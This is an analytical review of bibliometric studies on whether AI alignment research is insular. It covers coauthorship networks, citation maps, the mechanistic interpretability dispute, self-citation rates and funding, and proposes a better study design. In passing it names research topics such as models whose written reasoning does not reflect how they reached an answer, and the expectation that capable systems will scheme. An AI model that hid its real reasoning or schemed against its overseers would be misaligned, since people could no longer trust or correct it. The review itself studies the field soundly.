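The study's last measure is reachability, the share of author pairs connected by a chain of coauthors within a given number of steps. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The original preprint also reported 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. Within seven steps, 33.8% of pairs from different fields were connected, compared with an average of 34.8% for the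 two within-field figures, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Roytburg and Miller dropped this breakdown from the version published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but the headline results stayed the same.

The breakdown also makes the 21.5% look too high. With shuffled labels, the safety–ethics pairs are a random sample of all pairs, so their reachability should be close to the pool's average. That average would be about 18.6% if the pool contained only the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. The higher figure suggests that the shuffled labels also landed on mixed authors, who probably have more papers and shorter paths to everyone. If so, the separation between the fields accounts for less than two points of the gap, and the rest comes from comparing pure authors with better-connected ones.

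### Separate problems or separate communities

Roytburg and Miller suggest that the barriers between safety and ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields share many themes. A coauthorship network cannot establish this, because specialisation would produce the same gap if the fields work on different problems with different methods.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics half is 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. No equivalent conference exists for safety, so they built the other half from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One of them then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper to categories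 of risk and remedy. The categories came from both fields, so an ethics paper could receive a safety category and vice versa.

They found that AI ethics and AI safety have a good deal in common. Both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, the malicious use of AI and ways to teach a system human values. Facial recognition, racial disparities and the right to challenge an automated decision appear almost entirely in the ethics papers. The subjects found almost entirely in the safety papers include malicious tampering by outsiders with an AI agent's reward signals, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

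Ethics and safety researchers can share a subject and still do quite different work. Ethics researchers who study opaque models often ask whether the people affected by a decision get an explanation they can act on. Safety researchers more often try to find the parts of a neural network that produce a behaviour, in order to monitor or control it. Someone trained to interview loan applicants would have little to contribute to a paper on the inner workings of a network. The overlap in subject is therefore weaker evidence of a social barrier than it seems.

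*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar difference in methods. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, labeling 2,182 as safety research. Of these, 94% relied on automated metrics, and 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Researchers who run benchmarks on models and researchers who study the people affected by them need different skills, so they probably write few papers together.

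Specialisation of this kind can still leave gaps. Silva argues that safety research neglects racism, and reports that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. In the whole collection, 254 papers focus on race. Three ethics conferences published 55% of these, but only 2.5% of all the papers in the collection. Only three of the 254 papers described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The division of labour explains why these authors rarely write papers together, but it doesn't show that the division is a good one.

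Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether papers in one field discuss the other. They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read the full texts and score each paper from 1 to 4 on how substantively it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the concerns of both. They classed the 95.4% of papers that scored 1 or 2 on both scales as "disengaged". Only 59 papers engaged closely with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. Another 72 combined the concerns without much engagement, and 32 mainly attacked the other field.

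The 95.4% figure depends on a high bar for engagement. A paper that cites the other field in passing scores 2 for engagement and can still count as disengaged, as can a technical paper that has no reason to discuss the other field. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness, such as how well a model withstands manipulated inputs, while none of the 59 bridging papers did. Roughly three in ten of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, and a quarter with learning what people want. Contact between the fields seems to happen where their problems overlap. Without similar scores for other neighbouring specialties, it is hard to say whether 95.4% is unusual.

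The share of papers that mention the other field is more direct evidence on the charge that safety researchers ignore outsiders. About 40% of the safety papers refer to AI ethics, while 25% of the ethics papers refer to AI safety, so the ethics side is more closed by that measure. The comparison is rough because one half of the collection is the output of two conferences and the other is work from selected laboratories and people. Ethics papers were also more likely to reject the other field's framing outright (1.5%, against 0.3% of the safety papers).

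These scores are not very precise. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a subset of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figures are not an independent check on the model.

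### A network of 200 selected papers

In 2026 Anna Thieser and a colleague, both doctoral students in social science, posted coauthorship maps of AI safety on LessWrong and asked readers to look for mistakes in the data. They had hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers and found others through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and searches for prominent researchers. They then checked their selection against four reading lists, including one from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

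Chains of joint papers connect more than 95% of those authors in a single component. The students took this as a sign of a densely connected community. For comparison, *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) found 17,316 authors in a network of AI papers from 1998 to 2017, with only 675 of them, or 4%, in the largest component.

The size of the largest component depends heavily on how the papers were chosen, so this comparison is not good evidence that AI safety is more than twenty times as connected as AI research was. The 200 papers average at least nine authors each, and everyone on a paper is already connected, so the 200 teams need only a few people in common to form one component. Searching for papers by prominent researchers makes such overlap more likely, because each search tends to add papers that share an author with others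 in the sample. A random sample of 200 safety papers would probably be much more fragmented.

The maps also suggest that a small group holds the network together. Fewer than 10% of the authors list different affiliations on different papers, but they make up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them changed jobs mid-career, often between universities and companies. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an August 2026 conference abstract that appears to describe the same project, reports that researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect academia and industry.

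These percentages can both be correct only if far fewer than a quarter of the 1,815 authors score above the 75th percentile. A full quarter would be about 454 people, and 60% of those is 272, which is more than 10% of all the authors. Far fewer than a quarter can score above the 75th percentile if most authors are tied at zero. That would be expected here, because anyone with a single paper in the collection has coauthors who are all directly linked to one another and need no intermediary, and so has a score of zero.

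A person also needs at least two papers to have different affiliations across them. People with either trait therefore appear in the collection repeatedly, so the two traits would be correlated even if changing jobs had no effect on anyone's collaborations. Testing whether people who move between sectors really are the brokers would require comparing them with people who have the same number of papers but stayed in one sector.

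The students drew a second map of institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities scored higher on eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions whose partners also score highly. The students concluded that the companies' research is more insular. This fairly describes who appears on the papers, since a paper written entirely by a company's own staff creates no tie to another institution. The insularity may come more from secrecy about unreleased models than from a lack of interest in outside views.

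Institutions showed little preference for collaborating with others of their own type, such as universities with universities or companies with companies (assortativity was 0.087, where 0 means no preference). The students compared the field to a "trading zone", in which organisations with different aims exchange knowledge, money and computing power without merging. The low figure supports this, but assortativity tends to come out too low when one group is much larger than the others, and universities probably outnumber AI companies by a wide margin among the 363 institutions.

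Readers mostly objected to the choice of papers. One commenter thought 200 was far too few and pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had alone contributed to about 185. Adding the output of similar programmes would bring in perhaps 400 to 500 papers. The same commenter suspected that these programmes might explain why universities looked so central, because the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed this was possible and added that fellows might list the university where they are graduate students, so fellowship work would count as academic. The students promised to check how common this was.

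Another LessWrong user, josh l, argued that the conclusions depend on what a few forums and teachers treat as canonical, and asked for an analysis of citations. About 5,000 papers cite one of the 200 papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and even a strict filter for relevance would leave a much larger and different population. Thieser replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked which people or institutions would balance the selection. The students had considered citations but could not find a convincing way to adjust for each paper's age, and they thought a citation was more ambiguous than a joint paper. They had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the picture of a fragmented field, but they planned to compare their results with those from a larger, less selective collection.

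They also wanted to compare AI safety with another field, which would address the study's most serious gap. The candidates included another area of computer science, blockchain system design, and research on making AI more capable. Thieser thought capabilities research would make the richer comparison but would be less useful for judging whether the structure of AI safety is unusual. Until such a comparison exists, nobody can say whether 95% in one component, or an assortativity of 0.087, is high or low for a field with large companies in it.

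### How a field can be both divided and connected

The two coauthorship studies are compatible, because a single tie is enough to connect two sharply divided groups. For example, suppose two groups of 100 researchers are each connected internally, with 500 ties inside each group and only five between them. All 200 people belong to one component, although homophily is 99.5%.

The studies also looked for different divisions. Roytburg and Miller grouped people by subject, while Thieser and her colleague grouped institutions by type. A paper on deception in language models written jointly by researchers at Anthropic and Berkeley would count as a tie within safety in the first study and as a tie between a company and a university in the second. If most papers were like this one, the field would look closed by subject but open by sector.

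Celia Ford complained in Transformer that people at AI companies, non-profits and evaluation groups know one another too well. Frequent joint papers across those organisations would fit her account at least as well as they would fit healthy exchange, so openness across sectors does not answer the critics. In Janis's terms, a canon whose authors nearly all belong to one component of the coauthorship network is weak evidence of cohesion. The gap between safety and ethics is evidence of insulation, but only from one group of outsiders, many of whom study different problems.

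Mainstream machine learning researchers are the outsiders best placed to find mistakes in technical alignment work, but both studies leave out most of their work. Roytburg and Miller discarded nearly 96,000 of the papers they had collected before building the network, so an alignment researcher who also writes about computer vision or optimisation appears without any of the coauthors from those papers. Their labels also hide the collaborations that remain. An optimisation specialist who coauthors a safety paper is labelled a safety author because of it, or at least scored closer to one. If safety researchers recruited more such people, the safety group would grow, but none of the new ties would count as ties to outsiders.

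The full set of conference papers could support a better test. An analyst could classify people by what they had published before a given year, then count how many of established safety researchers' new coauthors came from outside the field. The same count for specialties of similar size and age, such as machine translation or federated learning, would be the baseline. If safety researchers recruited outsiders much less often than researchers in those specialties did, that would be far stronger evidence of insularity than the 83.1% figure.

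## Citations between alignment and machine learning, and self-citation

No published study appears to have counted citations in both directions between alignment research and mainstream machine learning. This gap matters because the groupthink charge is mainly about what alignment researchers read, and people read far more papers than they help to write. Anna Thieser and her colleague considered analysing citations for *What holds AI safety together?*, but mapped only coauthorship. Another 2026 project, which catalogued safety papers at machine-learning conferences, lists citation networks as possible future work.

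Earlier bibliometric work measured how fast safety research was growing and how often it was cited, but not which fields the citations came from. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research since 2015. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. This difference doesn't establish outside interest, because the average would be the same if all 33 citations came from other safety papers.

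A LessWrong post, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, offers crude evidence of who cites AI safety research. Its author had Anthropic's model Claude assemble about 350 safety papers, then collected every paper that cited at least three of them. Of the roughly 8,000 papers collected, Claude confidently classed about 3,000 as AI safety. The other 5,000 cited safety research but weren't clearly part of it, so researchers outside the field may use this work a good deal. But some of the 5,000 could be borderline safety papers, and a few widely used methods papers among the original 350 would attract citations from people with no interest in alignment. The collection also can't be used to measure how often safety researchers cite one another, because it includes only papers that cite at least three safety papers.

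### Safety research on a citation map

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, maintains a map of science that groups papers into clusters by citation links. Toner and Acharya (2022) used it in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* to find the literatures that safety research belonged to. They looked for work on robustness (preventing failures in unusual conditions or under attack), interpretability, and reward learning (having a system infer what people want instead of following a fixed objective).

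They began with keywords, which led them to 42 clusters. Reading titles cut these to 13. They then sampled papers from each and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the sample seemed relevant. The eight clusters contain 15,197 papers, and they sat in ordinary parts of machine learning and robotics:

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Inputs designed to fool a model |
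| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | Explaining neural networks, including rules extracted from them |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | Robots that learn from people |

The most cited interpretability paper was about visualising what happens inside image-recognition networks. The most cited reward-learning paper was a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya suspected that reward learning fitted under "AI safety" less well than the other two areas did, because much of the work seemed intended to make robots more responsive to their users. Their estimates of its relevance are also shaky, since they give 81% for one cluster in one place and 56% in another.

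Writing about AI risk as such was in a separate ninth cluster of 1,268 papers, which Toner and Acharya noticed although it did not meet their search criteria. Its most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. AI researchers wrote *Concrete Problems* for other AI researchers, to turn philosophical worries into technical problems, but on the citation map it was grouped with three books about the far future rather than with the technical work.

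This map is the closest thing to direct evidence that alignment, as a self-conscious project, was separate from machine-learning research on related problems. It suggests that thousands of people worked on robustness and reward learning without much reference to the literature on AI risk. But the map puts each paper only in the cluster where its links are densest, and doesn't show how many links it has to other clusters. A paper with slightly more links to the risk literature than to robotics would look the same as one with no links to robotics.

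Toner and Acharya also used an old version of the map, which CSET replaced in August 2021, before most of the alignment research on large language models existed. A new map might well look different, because training from human feedback, once a niche idea, is now a standard way of building commercial models.

### Who cites interpretability papers

The best study of citations to a single alignment-related topic covers interpretability within natural language processing. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, started with every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the field's two leading conferences. They added the papers that these cited or were cited by, for a total of 185,384. The conferences sort submissions into tracks, including one for interpretability and analysis. For papers from elsewhere, a classifier predicted the track from the title and abstract.

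Interpretability papers received more citations from outside their track than from inside it. Other tracks also received many of their citations from outside, but interpretability papers had the second-highest median betweenness centrality, after papers on large language models.

Classifier errors could inflate the outside share, since each interpretability paper it mislabels turns an inside citation into an outside one. Its overall score was only 0.61 out of 1, but it was better at separating interpretability from everything else, which is the distinction that matters here, with accuracies of 78% and 88% on two further test sets. Mosbach and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only papers whose tracks they knew.

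They then asked 138 researchers and practitioners how they used this work. Of those who did not work on interpretability, 60% said that it had given them research ideas. But the highly influential papers they examined from outside the track cited interpretability findings without being driven by them.

These results are encouraging about interpretability as a subject, but they are weak evidence about alignment researchers. Most of the papers come from academic language research, where people had their own reasons to study the inside of models. The finding also covers only incoming citations, which don't show whether a community's members read outsiders' work.

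### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

The most specific complaints about what alignment researchers read concern mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image-recognition networks. Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the series turned to language models.

Language researchers had been publishing similar analyses since at least 2016. They had held a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and ACL had given the subject its own track in 2020. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount that the newcomers did not engage with this community when they arrived, and describe the two groups as having similar goals and methods but different cultures. Many newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether,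 and joined because they thought language models might endanger humanity.

Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks, though important, failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote five other researchers who made similar remarks on social media. One of them, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a small classifier on a network's internal activity to find out what information that activity contains.

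One of their examples is activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from a different input to see which parts affect the answer. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Popular guides to the field also tend to start their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relied on them might never learn of the earlier literature.

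All this is testimony, and six people's complaints on social media don't measure how often mechanistic papers omit relevant work. Nobody posts to say that a paper's references were adequate. Saphra and Wiegreffe had themselves both published in the older tradition by 2019, but they got feedback on their paper from Olah and Nanda, so the other side did see their account.

The neglect was also mutual. Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many language researchers didn't know the community existed. Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared the findings would speed up the development of dangerous systems. That fear is unrelated to contempt for outsiders, but it would have the same effect on citation counts.

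Specialisation is a poor excuse in this case, because the two communities studied the same kind of model with many of the same methods. A better excuse is that the researchers had moved from computer vision to language, and people who change fields often don't know the literature of the new one. Olah's approach was new in computer vision, where most interpretability work consisted of highlighting the pixels that mattered to a decision, but it was less distinctive in language.

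Alignment researchers may also have picked up the habit of neglecting language researchers from mainstream machine learning, which neglected them too. Saphra analysed the papers at ICML 2020 and found that over three times as many cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any of the ACL conferences. Similarly, on the CSET map, Toner and Acharya found some work on how neural networks represent language in a cluster made up mainly of other language research, separate from the two large interpretability clusters.

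If migration explains the missing citations, they should become rarer as the newcomers learn the field. There are some signs of this. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences and to invite language researchers to speak at their meetings. But Nanda conceded at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability researchers were still not submitting to the specialised interpretability tracks.

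In their review of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write that the clash eventually led to a productive dialogue. Their history of the two communities relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it isn't independent evidence of the original neglect. Nobody seems to have done the obvious check of counting how many mechanistic papers in a sample cite the earlier work on the methods they use.

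### How much neighbouring fields cite themselves

Any figure for alignment would need a comparison field, and natural language processing is the best-documented candidate. Wahle and colleagues found that it became more insular over four decades, with its within-field citation share rising from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. The share did not reach the average of the 23 fields they studied until 2022.

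The trajectory suggests that young fields cite themselves little at first. In 1980 there was little language-processing research to cite, so papers in the field had to cite work from elsewhere. It would be more unusual for alignment research to cite itself heavily from the start than to do so increasingly as its literature grew.

However, the 23 fields in this average are whole disciplines such as medicine and psychology, while natural language processing had about 77,000 papers in a database of 209 million. A specialty that small must favor its own work much more strongly for that work to make up the same share of its references. Wahle and colleagues could not explain why the share had risen so much. The field had more of its own papers to cite as it grew, but other fields also grew without becoming inward-looking at the same rate.

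Their best-known figure comes from the abstract, which reports that the field's "cross-field engagement", as measured by their diversity index, fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. Those numbers match the index for incoming citations, which according to the body of the paper fell from 0.59 to 0.42 by 2010 and then to 0.31. The index for outgoing citations fell by only 0.18 between 1980 and 2020. The larger decline therefore seems to describe who cites language researchers, not whom they cite.

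Language researchers' references narrowed toward computer science, which received about 54% of them in 1990 and 83% in 2020. Less than 8% of their references overall went to linguistics. A field can therefore turn inward toward its own papers or toward its parent discipline. Alignment researchers who cited plenty of machine learning but little else would look open if we counted citations outside alignment, but closed if we counted only those outside machine learning.

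In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared communities that are closer in size. They collected 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 from eight language-processing venues, four computer vision conferences and NeurIPS, which represented machine learning in general. For the 21,633 papers with available reference lists, they kept only the references to other papers in the collection.

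They report how often each community cited another, relative to what would happen if authors chose papers from the collection at random. In the 2022–2024 period, NeurIPS papers cited other NeurIPS papers 2.26 times as often as chance would predict. The ratio was 2.12 for vision and 1.99 for language. Multiplying each ratio by the cited community's share of the collection turns it into an approximate percentage of references:

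| References from | To language | To NeurIPS | To vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| NeurIPS | 16% | 65% | 20% |
| Vision | 5% | 32% | 64% |

Language researchers have the lowest ratio but by far the highest within-field share, so language research looks the most open of the three by the first measure and the most closed by the second. Language researchers are also the largest group in the collection, which limits how high their ratio can go.

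The 82% also can't be compared with Wahle and colleagues' 40%, because the 82% counts only references to papers in the collection. The median paper had only four such references. Comparing the 82% with an alignment figure that counts all references would be meaningless, though it could make alignment look remarkably open.

Vision papers cite NeurIPS papers 12% more often than chance, although Muntakim and colleagues write that citation between communities is below chance for every pair. Their statement is true of a second network they built, which links papers by similar content rather than by citation.

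Links in the second network, which connect papers with similar content, were even more concentrated within communities than citations were, with ratios from 2.07 to 2.71. Subject matter alone could therefore account for all of the apparent insularity in these three fields, as the specialisation explanation predicts. This doesn't rule out insularity, because communities that don't read each other develop different vocabularies, which makes their papers look less similar than they are. But content similarity is a much fairer baseline than random choice, and nobody has applied it to alignment.

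### Passing mentions

Even a perfect citation count would treat a name in a long list of related work the same as a detailed criticism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show how much this can matter. If only mentions are counted, the safety papers in their collection look more open to AI ethics than the ethics papers do to AI safety.

The difference disappears when the count includes only papers that discuss the other field's positions. Out of nearly 1,800 papers in each field, 44 safety papers and 47 ethics papers do this. Among papers that mention the other field, about 94% of safety papers and about 90% of ethics papers never engage with its arguments.

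More than half of those 47 ethics papers mainly reject the safety field's framing, but a rejection should probably still count as contact in a test for groupthink, because a community that reads its critics closely enough to argue with them is not insulated from them.

These figures are about ethics. Engagement with machine learning would probably be much higher, because an alignment paper that trains a model has to use machine-learning methods and will cite the people who invented them. But citing the paper that introduced an optimiser or a dataset is routine, and it doesn't expose alignment researchers to outside opinions about their assumptions. Half of the references in alignment papers could be to mainstream machine learning without any of them being to a machine-learning researcher who disagreed with the field.

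### Self-citation

Normal self-citation rates vary widely between disciplines. *Patterns of self-citation across disciplines* (Snyder and Bonzi, 1998) found that self-citations made up 15% of references in the physical sciences, 6% in the social sciences and 3% in the humanities. A rate of 12% that would be ordinary in physics would therefore be unusually high in history.

The large author databases measure self-citation as a share of the citations a scientist receives, rather than of the references she makes. *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field* (Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues, 2019) covered about 100,000 highly cited scientists. For the median scientist, 12.7% of the citations to their work came from papers that they or their coauthors had written. The two measures can differ widely, because a scientist whom others cite often can have a low rate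 in the database even if she often cites herself. Suppose that 10 of the 100 references a researcher makes are to her own papers. Her self-citation rate is 10% of references made. As a share of citations received, it is 1% if her work has been cited 1,000 times in total, and 50% if it has been cited 20 times.

Self-citations tend to make up a high share of productive authors' references because these authors have more of their own work to cite. Someone with sixty earlier papers on a subject will often find that one of them is the natural reference, while a doctoral student writing a first paper has no earlier papers to cite. People who pursue one problem for years also build each paper on the last, and leaving out the earlier steps would make their work harder to follow.

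New topics raise the self-citation rate for a similar reason. Suppose a topic has only 20 papers and one researcher worked on five of them. If she cites the topic's papers without favouritism, a quarter of those references will be to her own work. If the topic has 500 papers ten years later and she has worked on 15, citing in the same way gives a rate of 3%.

Self-citations make up a larger share of a paper's early citations, because authors know about their own papers before anyone else does. In *A macro study of self-citation*, Dag Aksnes (2003) examined more than 45,000 Norwegian publications and found that 36% of the citations they received were self-citations, a share that fell when he followed the papers for longer. Papers with more authors also had more self-citations. Alignment papers are mostly recent and often have long author lists, so both factors should increase their self-citation.

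None of the studies of AI safety discussed so far reports a self-citation rate for alignment authors or laboratories. A rate of 20%, for example, would be weak evidence of insularity unless other young fields with large teams had much lower rates.

A laboratory's self-citation rate is even harder to interpret. When Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the concepts that are mixed together in a network's activity, many other groups followed with papers of their own. Those groups had good reason to cite Anthropic, and so did Anthropic's researchers in their later papers. A fairer measure would compare how often Anthropic's papers and other groups' papers on the topic cite Anthropic. If 20% of the references in Anthropic's papers went to Anthropic, and 15% of those in other groups' papers did, only the five-point difference would suggest favouritism.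 Because people change employers, a study should also report the rates for authors and organisations separately.

### A design for the missing study

Nobody has yet run a study like the one proposed here, although most of the data already exist. Researchers would first have to define the field's boundary, because nearly everything else depends on it. A strict collection could include only papers with the stated aim of preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals. A broad one could add all research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, whatever its motive. The CSET clusters suggest that the broad collection would be largely mainstream machine learning, so it would almost certainly look more open. If alignment appeared insular only in the strict collection, critics would have to limit their charge to researchers who state that aim.

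People who don't know the results should choose the papers based on their text, not their references. A collection assembled by following citations will look insular because of how the papers were chosen.

The reference lists should come from the papers themselves, including footnotes and links to web posts, which citation databases usually miss. Leaving these out can make alignment look more open than it is. If a paper cites 20 machine-learning papers, 10 alignment papers and 10 posts on the Alignment Forum, a database that ignores the posts would give it a within-field share of 33% instead of 50%. Posts should also count as citing documents, but in a separate analysis, because authors link more casually in a post than they cite in a paper.

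Citations from alignment to machine learning need to be measured as a share of all alignment references, and citations in the other direction as a share of all machine-learning references. Suppose that 1,000 alignment papers and 50,000 machine-learning papers each have 40 references. If half of the alignment references go to machine learning and 1% of the machine-learning references go to alignment, there are 20,000 citations in each direction. The counts are equal but the shares differ by a factor of 50, mostly because machine learning is so much larger. An analyst would therefore need to compare each share with the one that other specialties of the same size as alignment send and receive.

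Research on adversarial examples would make a good control for the strict collection, because it barely existed before 2014 and then grew quickly. Federated learning, which trains models on data that stay on many separate devices, is another young topic. The controls should also have funding similar to alignment's, since *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports greater insularity in AI papers that large technology companies pay for. Otherwise, a difference between alignment and university-based research might reflect only corporate money.

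Academic research on interpreting language models is an even better control for mechanistic interpretability. The two communities share a subject, so specialisation can't explain a failure to cite. Researchers from both could agree on a list of methods and the earliest papers to use each one. The analyst would then count how many later mechanistic interpretability papers on activation patching or probing cite any of the earlier academic work. The analyst should also run the test in reverse. The logit lens, a way of reading a model's developing answer from its intermediate layers, began in 2020 with a blog post by a pseudonymous author, and the analyst could count how many academic papers that use it cite the post.

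A text-matching test could extend this to the whole field. For each alignment paper, it would use pairs of earlier papers, one by insiders and one by outsiders, that were equally similar to it in text and had similar ages and citation counts. When authors cite only one paper in a pair, they should choose the insiders' paper about half the time if they have no preference. If alignment authors chose insiders in 70% of such pairs, and authors in the control fields did so in 55%, specialisation would be a much less plausible explanation. Excluding self-citations would show whether the preference was for colleagues or just for the authors' own papers.

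Finally, people would have to read a sample of the citations in context and record whether each was a passing mention, a use of a method or a discussion of an argument. Software is not yet reliable enough to replace them. Three annotators confirmed only 63% of the links that Muntakim and colleagues' system had labelled as disputes, because phrases such as "in contrast to" usually mark a difference in method rather than a disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's initial agreement with their language model was also modest.

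The sample would need to be fairly large because real engagement is rare. The readers would need about 720 citations from each field to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a field in which 6% of citations discuss the cited work's position from one in which 10% do. They should set aside routine references to software, datasets and standard methods before drawing the sample. They should also note whether each discussion challenges an assumption of the citing field, such as the expectation that capable systems will scheme, because groupthink would be most likely to suppress such challenges.

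## Where alignment researchers publish and who backs the papers

A researcher's choice of venue affects who reviews a paper and who finds it. A submission to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR may go to reviewers from anywhere in machine learning, while most comments on an Alignment Forum post come from people already working on alignment. Alignment researchers who avoided the general conferences would miss one kind of outside scrutiny. A safety-paper tracker that went online in 2026 shows that far more of this work now appears at those conferences, much of it by people with no visible tie to the established safety organisations.

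### Growth at the general conferences

The tracker covers all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class is for work on frontier models and misalignment, so a paper on biased loan decisions belongs under ethics. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, in the safety class.

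| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The safety share rose about 25-fold, but that multiple depends on a 2019 baseline of nine papers. If the model missed three papers that year, the true rise would be 19-fold. The almost ninefold increase since 2022 is more reliable because it starts from 48 papers.

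The tracker's creators revised their instructions to the model until the results fitted their criteria, but they announced the findings without an error rate. Even a low rate could matter because safety papers are rare. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the other papers, more than 500 of the 2,328 flagged papers would be mistakes. Its error rate must have been lower for the 2019 papers, since it flagged only 0.3% of them. But recent conferences have many more papers about language models, which are easier to confuse with safety research.

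### Papers with no link to a safety organisation

In a second pass, software searched the opening page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's employer, a source of support or a passing mention. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text could be retrieved, about 600, or 26%, had a confirmed link to something on the list.

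The model also assigned a lead organisation to each linked paper. MATS, the fellowship programme, led 48 papers, the Montreal research institute Mila led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. This ranking partly reflects the rules, under which a company counts as the leader only if its own staff led the work, while a fellowship programme can count as the leader of a paper that only acknowledges it. The creators also instructed the model to be lenient with non-corporate organisations, which inflated Mila's total. Counting every paper with at least one affiliated author gives Google DeepMind 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

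In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did (16%), and the number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804. The 2019 share is very unreliable, because two more or two fewer linked papers would have made it 78% or 33%. The years 2020 to 2025 are a better baseline. Subtracting the linked papers of 2019 and 2026 from the published total of 600 leaves about 445 among the 1,320 papers from those years, or roughly a third. The linked share seems to have halved since then, if the creators defined a link the same way in both counts and NeurIPS doesn't change the 2026 figure much.

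Missed links would not close that gap. The creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. More seriously, a paper without a link isn't necessarily by an outsider. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites MATS's figure that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. An alumnus who joins a university and publishes under its name would look like a newcomer from mainstream machine learning.

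### One dominant donor

Open Philanthropy, a donor now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers. The next most frequently thanked philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten, and the Future of Life Institute in eight. Coefficient Giving says that it and its main partner, Good Ventures, provide "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It admits, for example, that it was slow to act on its view that AI progress was making technical safety work more valuable.

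Open Philanthropy can dominate philanthropic funding without most of the research depending on it. The 120 papers that acknowledge its grants are about 5% of the safety papers that the creators could read, and a fifth of the linked ones. Up to 232 papers have an author from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic (fewer if some have authors from more than one). Company salaries therefore seem to support more of this work than Open Philanthropy's acknowledged grants do. The twelve-to-one ratio compares only philanthropic funders, so it leaves out public science agencies.

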